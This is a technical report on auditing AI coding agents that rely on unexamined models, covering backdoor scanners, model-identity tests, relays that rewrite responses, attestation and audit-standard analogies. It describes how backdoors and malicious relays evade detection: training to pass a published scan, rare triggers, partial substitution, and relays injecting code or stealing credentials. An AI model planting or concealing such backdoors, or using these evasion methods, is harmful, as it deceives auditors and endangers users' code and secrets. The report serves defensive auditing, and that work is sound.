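The scan has cut the company's estimate of the chance of a backdoor by a factor of about eight. The 88% is uncertain because it comes from only 41 models. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 95%. At the lower end, the remaining chance of a backdoor would be about 0.26%.

A bigger problem is that the calculation applies only to backdoors like those in the test, with a fixed phrase that produces a fixed response. The company is more worried about a model that leaks a key or writes insecure code while doing its normal work. Let *p* be the initial suspicion, *s* the share of tested backdoors that the scanner catches, and *q* the chance that a backdoor, if there is one, is of the tested kind. If the scanner catches none of the other kinds, the remaining chance after a clean scan is

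$$\frac{p(1-qs)}{1-pqs}$$

With *p* = 1% and *s* = 88%, the value of the scan depends mostly on *q*:

| Chance that a backdoor would be of the tested kind | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 0.91% |
| 0% | 1% |

The scanner found five of the six insecure-code backdoors, so assuming it catches nothing outside the main test is somewhat harsh. But six models are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely, and Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, so their results are a poor guide to backdoors activated by a subject or a kind of task.

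The scanner's false-alarm rate has little effect on how far an auditor can trust a clean result, but a large effect on how far they can trust an alarm. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a flagged model would have only about a 4% chance of containing a backdoor of the tested kind, compared with about 47% if the false-alarm rate were 1%. The scanner also reports the suspected trigger, so the auditor can check an alarm by trying the trigger on an isolated machine and seeing what the model does.

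These calculations also assume that the attacker isn't trying to pass the scan. Microsoft has published its method, so an attacker could run it on a backdoored model before release and keep training until the model passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues say an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful. Khilar's penalty attack shows that an attacker can evade a known test without giving anything up. A clean scan is better evidence against backdoors left by careless attackers or by people who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data.

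## Can a customer verify which model is being served?

A backdoor scan applies only to the file the auditor scanned. The company also needs to know whether that file is the one the developer released, and whether the same model is answering its agent's requests. If the company downloads the model, it can check the file with ordinary cryptography, but if someone else hosts it, the company usually has to judge which model is running from the answers it gets.

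### Hashes, signatures and AI bills of materials

The fingerprints in earlier sections are cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string.

A digital signature protects against an intruder who replaces both a file and its published hash. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

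$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key},\ H(\text{files}),\ \text{signature})=\text{valid}$$

OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, hashes each file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so one signature can cover the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. The developer can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the developer logs in with an existing identity, such as a company account, and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log, where developers can look for signatures they didn't make. The customer has to specify whose signature it expects, because otherwise a model signed by anyone would pass.

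Suppose a developer trains a model on poisoned data and signs the files without knowing about the backdoor. When the company downloads them for its coding agent, the hashes match and the signature is valid, because these are the files the developer signed. If an intruder later alters one weight on the hub, the next customer's check will fail, but the check can't detect the poisoning, which happened before the developer signed the files. A malicious publisher could likewise put a valid signature on a SilentCall model.

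An AI bill of materials records details such as a model's version, base model, training datasets, licence and file hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, have fields for this information. The customer can check the hashes but has to trust the supplier about the datasets. The list is probably most useful after something goes wrong. For example, if someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with these records can quickly identify which of its agents use a model derived from it.

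### Comparing a hosted model's answers with a trusted copy

A customer of a hosted model can't access the weights file being served, so they can't verify the model by checking the file's hash. Asking the model for its name is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models a system prompt stating that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally said they were. Checking whether the answers are identical to those from a known copy of the model doesn't work either. When the researchers turned off random sampling and sent 100 queries to several hosting services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the same model. They attribute this to differences in hardware and serving software.

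An auditor therefore has to compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. They asked for continuations of 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with about ten answers per passage, and collected the same from a trusted copy. The test measures the distance between the two sets of answers:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

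*P* is the trusted copy, *Q* is the hosted service, and the *y*'s are answers to the same prompt. The function *k* counts the positions where two answers have the same token, and 𝔼 means the average. If both run the same model, the service's answers resemble the trusted copy's answers as closely as those resemble one another, and the distance is about zero.

With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model a median of 77.4% of the time. It did better when the service ran a different model, detecting every such swap except some within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies behind these services, as the paper discloses. All of Together AI's services passed. A service can fail without running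 a different model, because compressing the weights or implementing a setting wrongly can also change the answers.

The test becomes much weaker if the provider swaps the model on only some requests. If a share *ε* of the answers comes from another model *R*, the formula gives

$$\text{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R\big)=\varepsilon^2\,\text{MMD}(P,R)$$

A provider that substitutes 20% of its answers therefore leaves only 4% of the original distance for the auditor to detect. This fits the finding by Cai and colleagues that the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model and the rest from the original. They also point out that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

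### Newer tests

A test published in October 2026 copes better with partial substitution. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, starts from the observation that honest providers differ in their settings, which shifts all their answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look out of place. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and gives each answer from the service a score:

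$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token *t*, *s<sub>t</sub>* measures how unlikely the token is under the claimed model, and *H<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² are the expected value and variance of *s<sub>t</sub>*. The auditor adjusts the model's temperature until the scores average about zero, which removes the shift that affects all the answers. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the genuine model's count under various ordinary settings.

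The researchers tried the test on 26 honest services, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Model Equality Testing, detected no substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared the tests.

The test can still fail badly. In one experiment, a service claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but used the previous release for 10% of ordinary user requests. The test detected the substitution 69% of the time when one host served the older model, but 0% of the time when the developer's own platform served it. Doubling the number of requests did not improve the 0% rate.

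*API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the official service for comparison. The auditor repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour some options over others, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. The auditor asks five questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

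The researchers tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. *KBF* (2026), which uses factual questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 test substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls where the claimed model was the one served.

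These results are impressive, but the 240 pairs and the 99.5% figure are for services that replaced the model on every request. Miao and colleagues also found that changing a service's settings could make an honest service fail. A dishonest service could presumably also notice a customer asking for a random number 50 times.

### What resellers deliver

Most of this research is about relays, services that accept requests for many models and forward them to the providers, often at a discount. Shadow APIs are unofficial relays that sell access without disclosing where they get it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers. It tested eight models at each of three services, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed an identity check. Two of the services sold "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight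 model.

Some of these failures are hard to explain as fraud. In four of the 11, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would have little financial reason to make that substitution. The identity check can also be wrong. In a controlled trial, it failed 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing missed about 19% of them.

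A service can also pass the identity check but perform badly. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. If the company's coding agent received answers that much worse, confirming the model's identity would be of little use.

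In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays selling newer models, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They compared the relays' answers to 25 questions per model with the official services' answers. Seven of the ten cheap relays differed noticeably on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At one cheap relay, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% correctly, while the official model got every question right. However, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers didn't select the relays at random.

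They tested again 11 to 18 days later. Seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a warning. One relay that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra now scored 25 percentage points lower and sometimes stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. It may have been sending some requests to an older model. A relay that passes one test may therefore fail another two weeks later.

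In simulations by Wu and colleagues, their test raised a warning only 4% of the time when the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers presented as GPT-6 Astra's.

Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. A hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain this surplus. An agent auditor should investigate it, because the model may have read instructions that the harness never sent and so never logged.

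### Why these tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose someone replaces the coding agent's hosted model with a copy that behaves identically unless a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1 of every 5,000 requests. As with test runs before deployment, an auditor's 200 requests will probably not include the phrase. Even if one does, an honest service might also produce a single odd answer. Under the formula for partial substitution, changing 1 in 5,000 answers reduces the distance to one 25-millionth of its original value.

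Planting the backdoor may also change the model's ordinary answers, so a careless attacker might fail the equality test. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Like a valid signature, a match with the trusted copy is no evidence against a backdoor that was already in the developer's official release.

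### Relays that rewrite the answer

A relay can also use the requested model but change its response before passing it to the agent. The connections from the agent to the relay and from the relay to the provider are both encrypted, but the relay can read everything that passes between them. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that nothing verifies that the model wrote the tool call an agent runs. If a relay replaces a command with another valid one, the harness runs the replacement and logs it as the model's.

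In experiments on real bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework, a dishonest relay got a hidden vulnerability into the code 69% of the time while the project's public tests still passed, so the developer saw a successful fix. Statistical tests of the model's writing wouldn't help much here, because the genuine model can still write all the surrounding text.

Some relays already do this. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen relays touched cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key had passed through it. The LiteLLM compromise described earlier also involved software that sits between the customer and the model provider.

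Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because they tested mostly commercial services that accepted ordinary payment methods, and sent simple requests with no credentials to steal. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, which the official services never did. All the calls were harmless, and none appeared in the second round.

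Two of the malicious relays in the study by Liu and colleagues attacked only under certain conditions, to avoid detection. To an agent auditor, such a relay looks just like a backdoored model, because in both cases the agent behaves well for weeks and then runs a harmful command that nothing in its context explains. An investigator who replays the incident should therefore also send the same requests directly to the provider. If the harmful command appears only through the relay, the relay is the more likely cause.

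The provider could prevent this by signing its responses. Luo and colleagues built a system in which the provider signs the parts of a response that the agent will execute, and a small program on the customer's computer checks the signature before anything runs. In their tests, it blocked every altered response, rejected no unaltered ones and added almost no delay. But providers have to adopt it, and in April 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that none enforced this kind of protection. A signature also proves only that the response came from the provider, so if the provider's model has a backdoor, its harmful commands will still carry valid signatures.

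Until providers sign their responses, the simplest protection is to connect directly to the provider. A company that needs a relay can still have the harness reject calls to tools disabled in the request.

### Unannounced changes and when to repeat an audit

Even a direct connection to an honest provider doesn't guarantee the same service every day. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic explained why some of Claude's answers got worse during August and early September. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting.

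Many providers let customers pin a version by requesting a dated snapshot instead of a general name that may later point to a newer model. Pinning is worth doing, and the audit report should give the exact version. But the bugs at Anthropic were in the routing and serving software, so pinning wouldn't have prevented them. Relays can also make the version unclear. One relay that Wu and colleagues tested returned a dated name for GPT-6 Astra in 101 of 185 responses and an undated one in the rest.

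Since a change of model mainly affects the findings about behaviour, an auditor could use the following schedule:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model, its version or its provider | All findings about the model's behaviour |
| The relay, or the rules for falling back to another model | Behaviour, and which service produced each response |
| A downloaded model's files or serving software | Hashes and signatures, then a sample of the behaviour tests |
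| The harness's instructions, tools or permissions | Behaviour, and the limits outside the model |
| Nothing that anyone has announced | A cheap daily comparison with earlier answers |

The daily comparison doesn't need a trusted copy, because Gao and colleagues designed their test to work with a service's earlier answers as the reference. The multiple-choice test by Miao and colleagues could also make this comparison, for at most about $18 a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise around 18 false alarms a year, so the company should repeat the test after any alarm before paying for a new audit. The test would catch a complete change of model, but probably not a fault like the one at Anthropic that affected 0.8% of requests.

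### Attestation

Attestation lets a customer check the server itself. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the server's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. That software can then hash the model's weights and add that hash to the evidence. The customer checks the chip maker's signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends requests only over a connection that ends inside the protected environment.

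The customer therefore needs to know which hashes to expect. For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate them from the published files. The provider of a closed model could publish a hash while keeping the weights secret. The customer would learn nothing about what the weights contain, but could tell whether they had changed since the last audit. The serving software matters too, because it could pass an attestation and still add a hidden prompt. Cai and colleagues say the software should be open source so that outsiders can check what it does.

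Speed is not a serious obstacle, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by less than 3%, though the first token of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. The test didn't cover the largest models, which run on many chips at once.

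Some companies already use attestation for AI. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, runs Apple's own models, and a customer's device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Attestation is much less common among services that sell access to other companies' models. Wu and colleagues note that the ordinary interfaces of the relays they tested support neither attestation nor signed responses.

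With attestation, the customer trusts the hardware instead of the provider's word. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server extracts the keys that sign Intel's attestations. The attacker can then produce valid-looking evidence for software that isn't running in a protected environment. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from their threat models, but the provider, whose honesty the customer wants to check, has physical access to the server or rents it from a data centre that does.

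## How do other kinds of audit treat a supplier they do not examine?

Even an auditor who uses signatures, scans and attestation will leave some of the model unexamined. Accountants have the same problem with data centres, and product evaluators with computer chips. Both follow rules about what to record when they leave a supplier out. Programmers have a harder version, because they depend on compilers they can't fully inspect.

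### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses how well a service company protects its customers' systems and data, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Customers rely on it instead of sending in their own auditors.

Suppose a software company sells the coding agent as a service and uses a hosted model. Accountants would call the model's provider a subservice organisation, meaning a supplier whose controls the company needs in addition to its own. The company can treat this supplier in one of two ways.

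Under the carve-out method, the supplier's services stay outside the examination. The company must still describe what the supplier does, which controls it expects the supplier to operate, and how it monitors them, according to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The auditor doesn't test those controls. The carve-out method is common enough that AICPA's SOC 2 guide includes a template for it, *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

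Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the supplier too. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that the supplier must agree to take part, give the auditor access to its systems and staff, and accept joint responsibility for the description of the combined system. Large suppliers with thousands of customers seldom cooperate to this extent, and they usually have their own SOC reports. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* also calls the inclusive method uncommon, and refers readers to AICPA's DC Section 200 for the formal criteria. A company that sells one coding agent is unlikely to get its auditor into a frontier developer's data centre, so the carve-out is the more realistic precedent.

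In a carve-out for the coding agent, the company might state that the provider runs the model and returns its responses. It might also state that it expects the provider to limit who can change the weights, review changes to the serving software, and announce new versions. It would add that it reads the provider's SOC 2 report every year and compares a sample of answers every day. A customer could then ask whether the provider follows these controls.

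Management remains responsible whichever method it chooses, according to the AICPA guide quoted by the audit firm Linford & Co. The monitoring can be limited. Linford & Co reports that the most common form is obtaining and reading the supplier's own SOC report, and that a carve-out needs to list only broad categories of controls. An entry such as "The provider manages changes to its systems" might therefore be enough. The provider's report may also carve out the cloud company whose servers it rents.

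A provider's SOC 2 report could be useful evidence of faithful service, since an auditor can test who has permission to change a server. It would be much weaker evidence that the weights are clean, because a provider with excellent access controls could still train its model on poisoned data.

The carve-out also works poorly for downloaded models. If the company downloaded the weights once from a little-known publisher, the publisher has no ongoing controls for the company to monitor. The company is then the only party that can check anything, and a carve-out would give the false impression that someone else was checking.

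Accountants don't allow a carve-out in some kinds of report, such as the one from AICPA's cybersecurity risk management examination. Management is responsible for every control in its security programme, including those that other companies operate, and has to describe them all, according to a table comparing the examination with SOC 2 (US Department of Labor, 2022, citing an AICPA guide).

### Common Criteria: assumptions about the environment

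Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. It separates the product from its operational environment, which is everything around the product that the evaluator doesn't examine.

The developer writes a security target, a document that lists the threats, assumptions and security objectives. The evaluator treats the assumptions as true, and they are "not tested in any way". For that reason, the standard allows assumptions about the environment but never about the product's own behaviour. The evaluator does, however, check whether the assumptions are realistic for that type of product.

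Each assumption must also lead to at least one objective for the environment, with a written explanation of why meeting the objective makes the assumption true. For example, a developer might assume that an operating system will never be exposed to an untrusted network except through one protocol. The matching objective would require the customer to block everything else, which the customer could do by buying a firewall that has already been evaluated. Similarly, if the developer assumes that the model's responses reach the agent unaltered, the objective could require the customer to connect directly to the provider.

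It is difficult to decide whether the model belongs to the product or the environment. If it is part of the product, the developer can't assume that it behaves well. But the standard puts third-party components in the environment if the evaluator can't examine them because the evidence is unavailable, with an objective that the component "works as intended". A developer could classify a hosted model this way.

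This would satisfy the rule, but the evaluator would be assuming most of what the customer wants to know. The objective would also be unrealistic if it meant the model never does harm, because sound models sometimes follow injected instructions. It would be more honest to state a narrower objective, such as "the service runs release 2.1 without changes to the weights or prompt". The evaluator could then examine whether the harness limits the damage when that release misbehaves.

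### Reusing a certificate for an underlying component

Common Criteria also lets evaluators build on one another's work. A smartcard, for example, consists of a chip and the software that runs on it. One evaluator examines the chip, and later evaluators reuse the results for each card that contains it. They still test the finished card, because the software may use the chip wrongly.

The chip's full evaluation report contains trade secrets, so its evaluator prepares a shorter version for the people evaluating cards. This version must identify the chip and its tested configuration, describe the attacks the evaluator considered and the test results, and explain any remaining weaknesses that the card's software must handle. The software must not rely on chip functions that the chip's evaluation left out.

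This would be a good arrangement for agents. An independent evaluator with access to a closed model could test it once and give agent auditors a confidential account of which backdoor searches it ran, on which version, and what those searches couldn't detect. The agent auditors would then concentrate on the harness and on how the model behaves inside it. A chip evaluator can describe a fairly well-defined set of attacks, but nobody can list all the triggers a model might have, so the most useful part of the account would be its description of what remained untested.

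### What happens when the component changes

A Common Criteria certificate covers only the versions and configurations in the security target. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), gives the example of a product whose certificate no longer applies once it goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1.

The developer doesn't necessarily have to start again. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard, sets out three procedures:

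- Maintenance is for minor changes. The developer analyses the effects of the change, and the certification authority adds the new version to the existing certificate. This can generally continue for up to two years after certification.
- Re-evaluation is for major changes. An independent evaluator examines the new version, reusing earlier results where they still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.
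- Re-assessment is for a product that hasn't changed but faces new methods of attack. The evaluator repeats the vulnerability analysis.

CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) adopts a newer version of these rules, from February 2024, for Sweden. Japan's scheme also distinguishes maintenance from re-assessment (IPA, *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*).

How an evaluation treats a changed component depends on where the developer drew the boundary of the certified product. In a smartcard evaluation, the chip is part of the certified product, so a new chip means a new version of the card. The card's evaluator also needs a valid, up-to-date report on the chip, and the authority may ask for new tests if attacks have improved since that report. But if the component is part of the product's environment, CCDB suggests that a change is probably minor as long as the interface stays the same.

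That guideline would be dangerous for an agent, because a provider can put a different model behind an identical interface. The 2021 rules do allow a sensible decision, because they set no fixed method for separating major from minor changes and state that a small change can have far-reaching effects. A new model should count as a major change for an agent's behaviour, wherever the line between major and minor is drawn.

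Re-assessment is also worth copying. If researchers publish a better scanner or find a backdoor in a related model, the company has a reason to re-assess its own model even though the file has not changed.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a compiler without it appearing in any source code. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force study of Multics, an early operating system.

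Thompson's compiler detected when it was compiling the Unix login program and added a password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler detect its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete them from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the corrupted compiler would get another corrupted compiler, which would still add his password to the login program.

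Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He noted that he could have hidden the backdoor in other programs that handle programs instead of a compiler, or even in the instructions built into hardware, where it would be even harder to find. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. The corrupted compiler didn't leave the company.

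Thompson showed in the lecture that a reviewer can read every line of a system's source and still miss a backdoor, because it is in a tool the reviewer took for granted. An agent auditor who reads the whole harness but takes the model for granted is in much the same position. The lecture is therefore better evidence against trusting the model by default than for it, although people sometimes cite it as proof that everyone has to trust something, so an auditor may as well trust the model.

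### Wheeler's reply: compile it twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect Thompson's attack with the help of a second compiler. Henry Spencer had proposed the idea in a short post in 1998. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code and *T* an unrelated compiler. Writing *c*(*s*, *X*) for the result of compiling *s* with *X*, the usual case is:

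$$B_1=c(s,T),\qquad B_2=c(s,B_1),\qquad \text{then check whether } B_2=A$$

The tester first compiles the suspect's source with *T*. The result, *B*<sub>1</sub>, won't be identical to *A*, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if *A* came from that source, *B*<sub>1</sub> should behave as *A* does. The tester then uses *B*<sub>1</sub> to compile the source again, producing *B*<sub>2</sub>. Two programs that behave identically should produce identical output from the same input, so *B*<sub>2</sub> should match *A* bit for bit. *A* never runs during these two steps, so it can't insert anything. If the files differ, either *A* contains something that isn't in its source or one of the method's assumptions is false.

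The tester should first check that *A* can reproduce itself from its own source. A corrupted compiler would pass this check too, but a failure reveals mistakes in the set-up, such as a missing setting.

Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The compiler *T* can contain malicious code, as long as none of it affects the test. The compiler that *s* describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A perfect match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code.

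### Can two models check each other?

An auditor could try something similar by giving the same requests to two independent models and comparing their tool calls. This can be useful, but it lacks most of what makes Wheeler's method conclusive.

Unlike two compilers for the same language, two models have no common specification to follow. If a developer asks for the README, one model may display the file immediately and another may list the folder first, and both are doing what was asked. Wheeler's method never requires two different compilers to produce the same file, but an auditor comparing two models has to interpret different outputs.

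Models also aren't deterministic. Wheeler advises treating uncontrolled variation in a compiler as a defect and fixing it before the test. This is hard with a hosted model, whose answers can differ from a reference copy's even with random sampling turned off. The auditor would have to compare something broader, such as which files and addresses each command touches, and accept some false alarms.

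Wheeler's test needs only the compiler's source code as input, and Thompson's attack has to activate on that input to survive. A model's trigger could be almost anything, so comparing two models before deployment could miss it, as any other test could. The company could instead run the second model alongside the agent and give it every real request. In the SilentCall case, both models would receive the year 2026, and only the backdoored one would be likely to propose the upload. The auditor wouldn't need to know the trigger. However, the company would have to pay for a second model and, if that model was hosted, show its code to a second supplier.

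The comparison fails if both models have the same backdoor. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, others were more likely to fail on it too. Wheeler argues that such shared failures hardly affect his method, because a deliberate, self-copying attack is extremely unlikely to appear by accident in two unrelated compilers.

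That defence is weaker for models, because their developers collect much of the same public text. They may also start from the same base model or train on another model's outputs. Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of containing a certain backdoor. If the chances are independent, both have it in 1 case in 10,000. If one in ten of the first model's backdoors comes from poisoned text that also reached the second, the figure is about 1 in 900:

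$$0.01\times(0.1+0.9\times0.01)\approx0.11\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show that a little shared data can remove much of the benefit of a second model. A company can reduce the overlap by choosing models that have different developers and different base models. Wheeler also recommends using a compiler much older than the suspect one, because its developers could hardly have planned for a program that didn't exist yet. Similarly, a model can't have learned a backdoor from documents that appeared after its training. But an old model may be easier to hijack and worse at the work, which would cause more disagreements.

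Repeating the training itself would be closer to Wheeler's method. Someone would run the developer's published recipe on the same data, using independent software, and check whether the weights matched exactly. This would require complete data, deterministic training and a great deal of money. A match could show that nobody had altered the weights during or after training, but it would not show that they were free of backdoors, because poisoned documents would produce the same backdoor both times. Nobody can check for such documents by reading all of a large model's training data, as a programmer can realistically do with a compiler's source.

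The idea is more practical for converted files. When a stranger publishes a compressed version of an official model along with the exact settings, the company can repeat the conversion and compare the results. If the conversion is deterministic, a match shows that the stranger changed nothing else.

### A research paper's scope and a customer's report

Compared with these practices, the one-sentence exclusions in agent audit papers tell the reader very little.

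| Practice | What the reader learns about the unexamined part | Who checks it | What happens when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 carve-out | Its role, the controls expected there and how the company monitors them | The company, often by reading the supplier's own report | The company has to notice through its monitoring |
| Common Criteria assumption | What must be true, and what the customer must do about it | The customer, if anyone | Probably a minor change if the interface is the same |
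| Common Criteria composite evaluation | Which attacks an earlier evaluator tried, and which weaknesses remain | The earlier evaluator | The new evaluator needs an up-to-date report |
| One-sentence exclusion | Which attacks the study leaves out | Nobody | The paper gives no rule |

It would be unfair to hold this research paper to the standards of an assurance report, because nobody relies on its assumption that GPT-5 is sound when deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's code. Li and colleagues state their exclusion so that readers know which attacks their results cover, and one sentence is enough for that. They also say that Agent-BOM doesn't replace sandboxing or access control.

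A customer might do that after reading an audit report. If a security firm adopts Agent-BOM and copies the threat model into its reports, the sentence that limits an experiment also becomes a condition on which the customer's security depends. The customer then needs to know what supports that condition and when it stops being true.

### A specimen statement

Two recent proposals for listing an agent's components suggest how such a statement could begin. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) records the model's provider, name, version and hosting mode, with a link to a separate AI bill of materials. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds a hash of the weights for open models. For closed models, whose weights the operator can't hash, it proposes a certificate in which the provider ties the model's name to a particular version of its service. The proposal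 is still a concept and has no working tool.

These entries identify the model, but an auditor would still have to add the evidence for each claim and the findings that depend on that claim. The following example, with invented companies, model and results, is for a coding agent that uses an open-weight model hosted on another company's servers.

> The agent uses Example Coder 30B, release 2.1, a model from Example AI. Example Cloud runs the model, and the agent connects to it directly. The auditor downloaded a reference copy on 2 November 2026 and lists its hashes in an appendix. The auditor did not examine Example AI's training or Example Cloud's servers.

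| Claim | Evidence | Who supplied it | What would reopen the audit | Findings that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine weights | The reference copy matches the signed release | Example AI signed the files; the auditor checked them | A new release, or a break-in at Example AI | The use of Example AI's published test results |
| Clean weights | Not established. One scan for fixed trigger phrases found nothing; no test covered triggers based on a subject or task | The auditor | A backdoor in a related model, a better scanner, or a harmful action that nothing in the logs explains | Resistance to injection, refusal to send out keys, and the security of the agent's code |
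| Faithful service | 200 answers showed no significant difference from the reference copy; no attestation | The auditor made the comparison; Example Cloud stated the version | A failed daily comparison, or a change of host, version or serving software | All findings about behaviour, and the attribution of logged decisions to release 2.1 |

> Three findings do not depend on any of these claims. The agent's account cannot change the main copy of the code without a second person's approval, cannot reach any address except the code server, and cannot delete backups. The auditor tested these limits by replacing the model with a script that requested each forbidden action.

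## Who is responsible for assessing the model?

An agent auditor could reasonably leave the model out of the audit if someone else were examining it. The developer is the obvious candidate because it has the weights and the training records. Leading developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, and some publish longer risk reports that outsiders occasionally review. Standards bodies and the European Union also have guidance or law on poisoned models. But very little of this would help a customer determine whether a particular model has a backdoor.

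### What developers promise about their weights

Developers' commitments to protect their weights are mostly about preventing theft. RAND's influential early report *Securing AI Model Weights: Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models* (2024) describes 38 ways to attack a developer's systems and proposes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework later used these levels and recommended stronger protection for models with more dangerous capabilities. This makes sense if the concern is that a thief could run the stolen model without the developer's safeguards.

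Controls that prevent someone from stealing a model's weights don't always prevent someone from planting a backdoor. Letting fewer people access the weights helps against both. A limit on how much data can leave the developer's network makes it hard to copy the weights, but it wouldn't stop an employee from adding 250 documents to a training set. To guard against that, the developer needs a second person to approve changes to the data and a record of who made them. If a developer states that it "secures its weights", an auditor should ask whether it means controls against theft, backdoors or both.

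One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic counts misalignment as engineered if someone caused it on purpose, including by poisoning data. The claim would therefore cover the backdoors discussed here.

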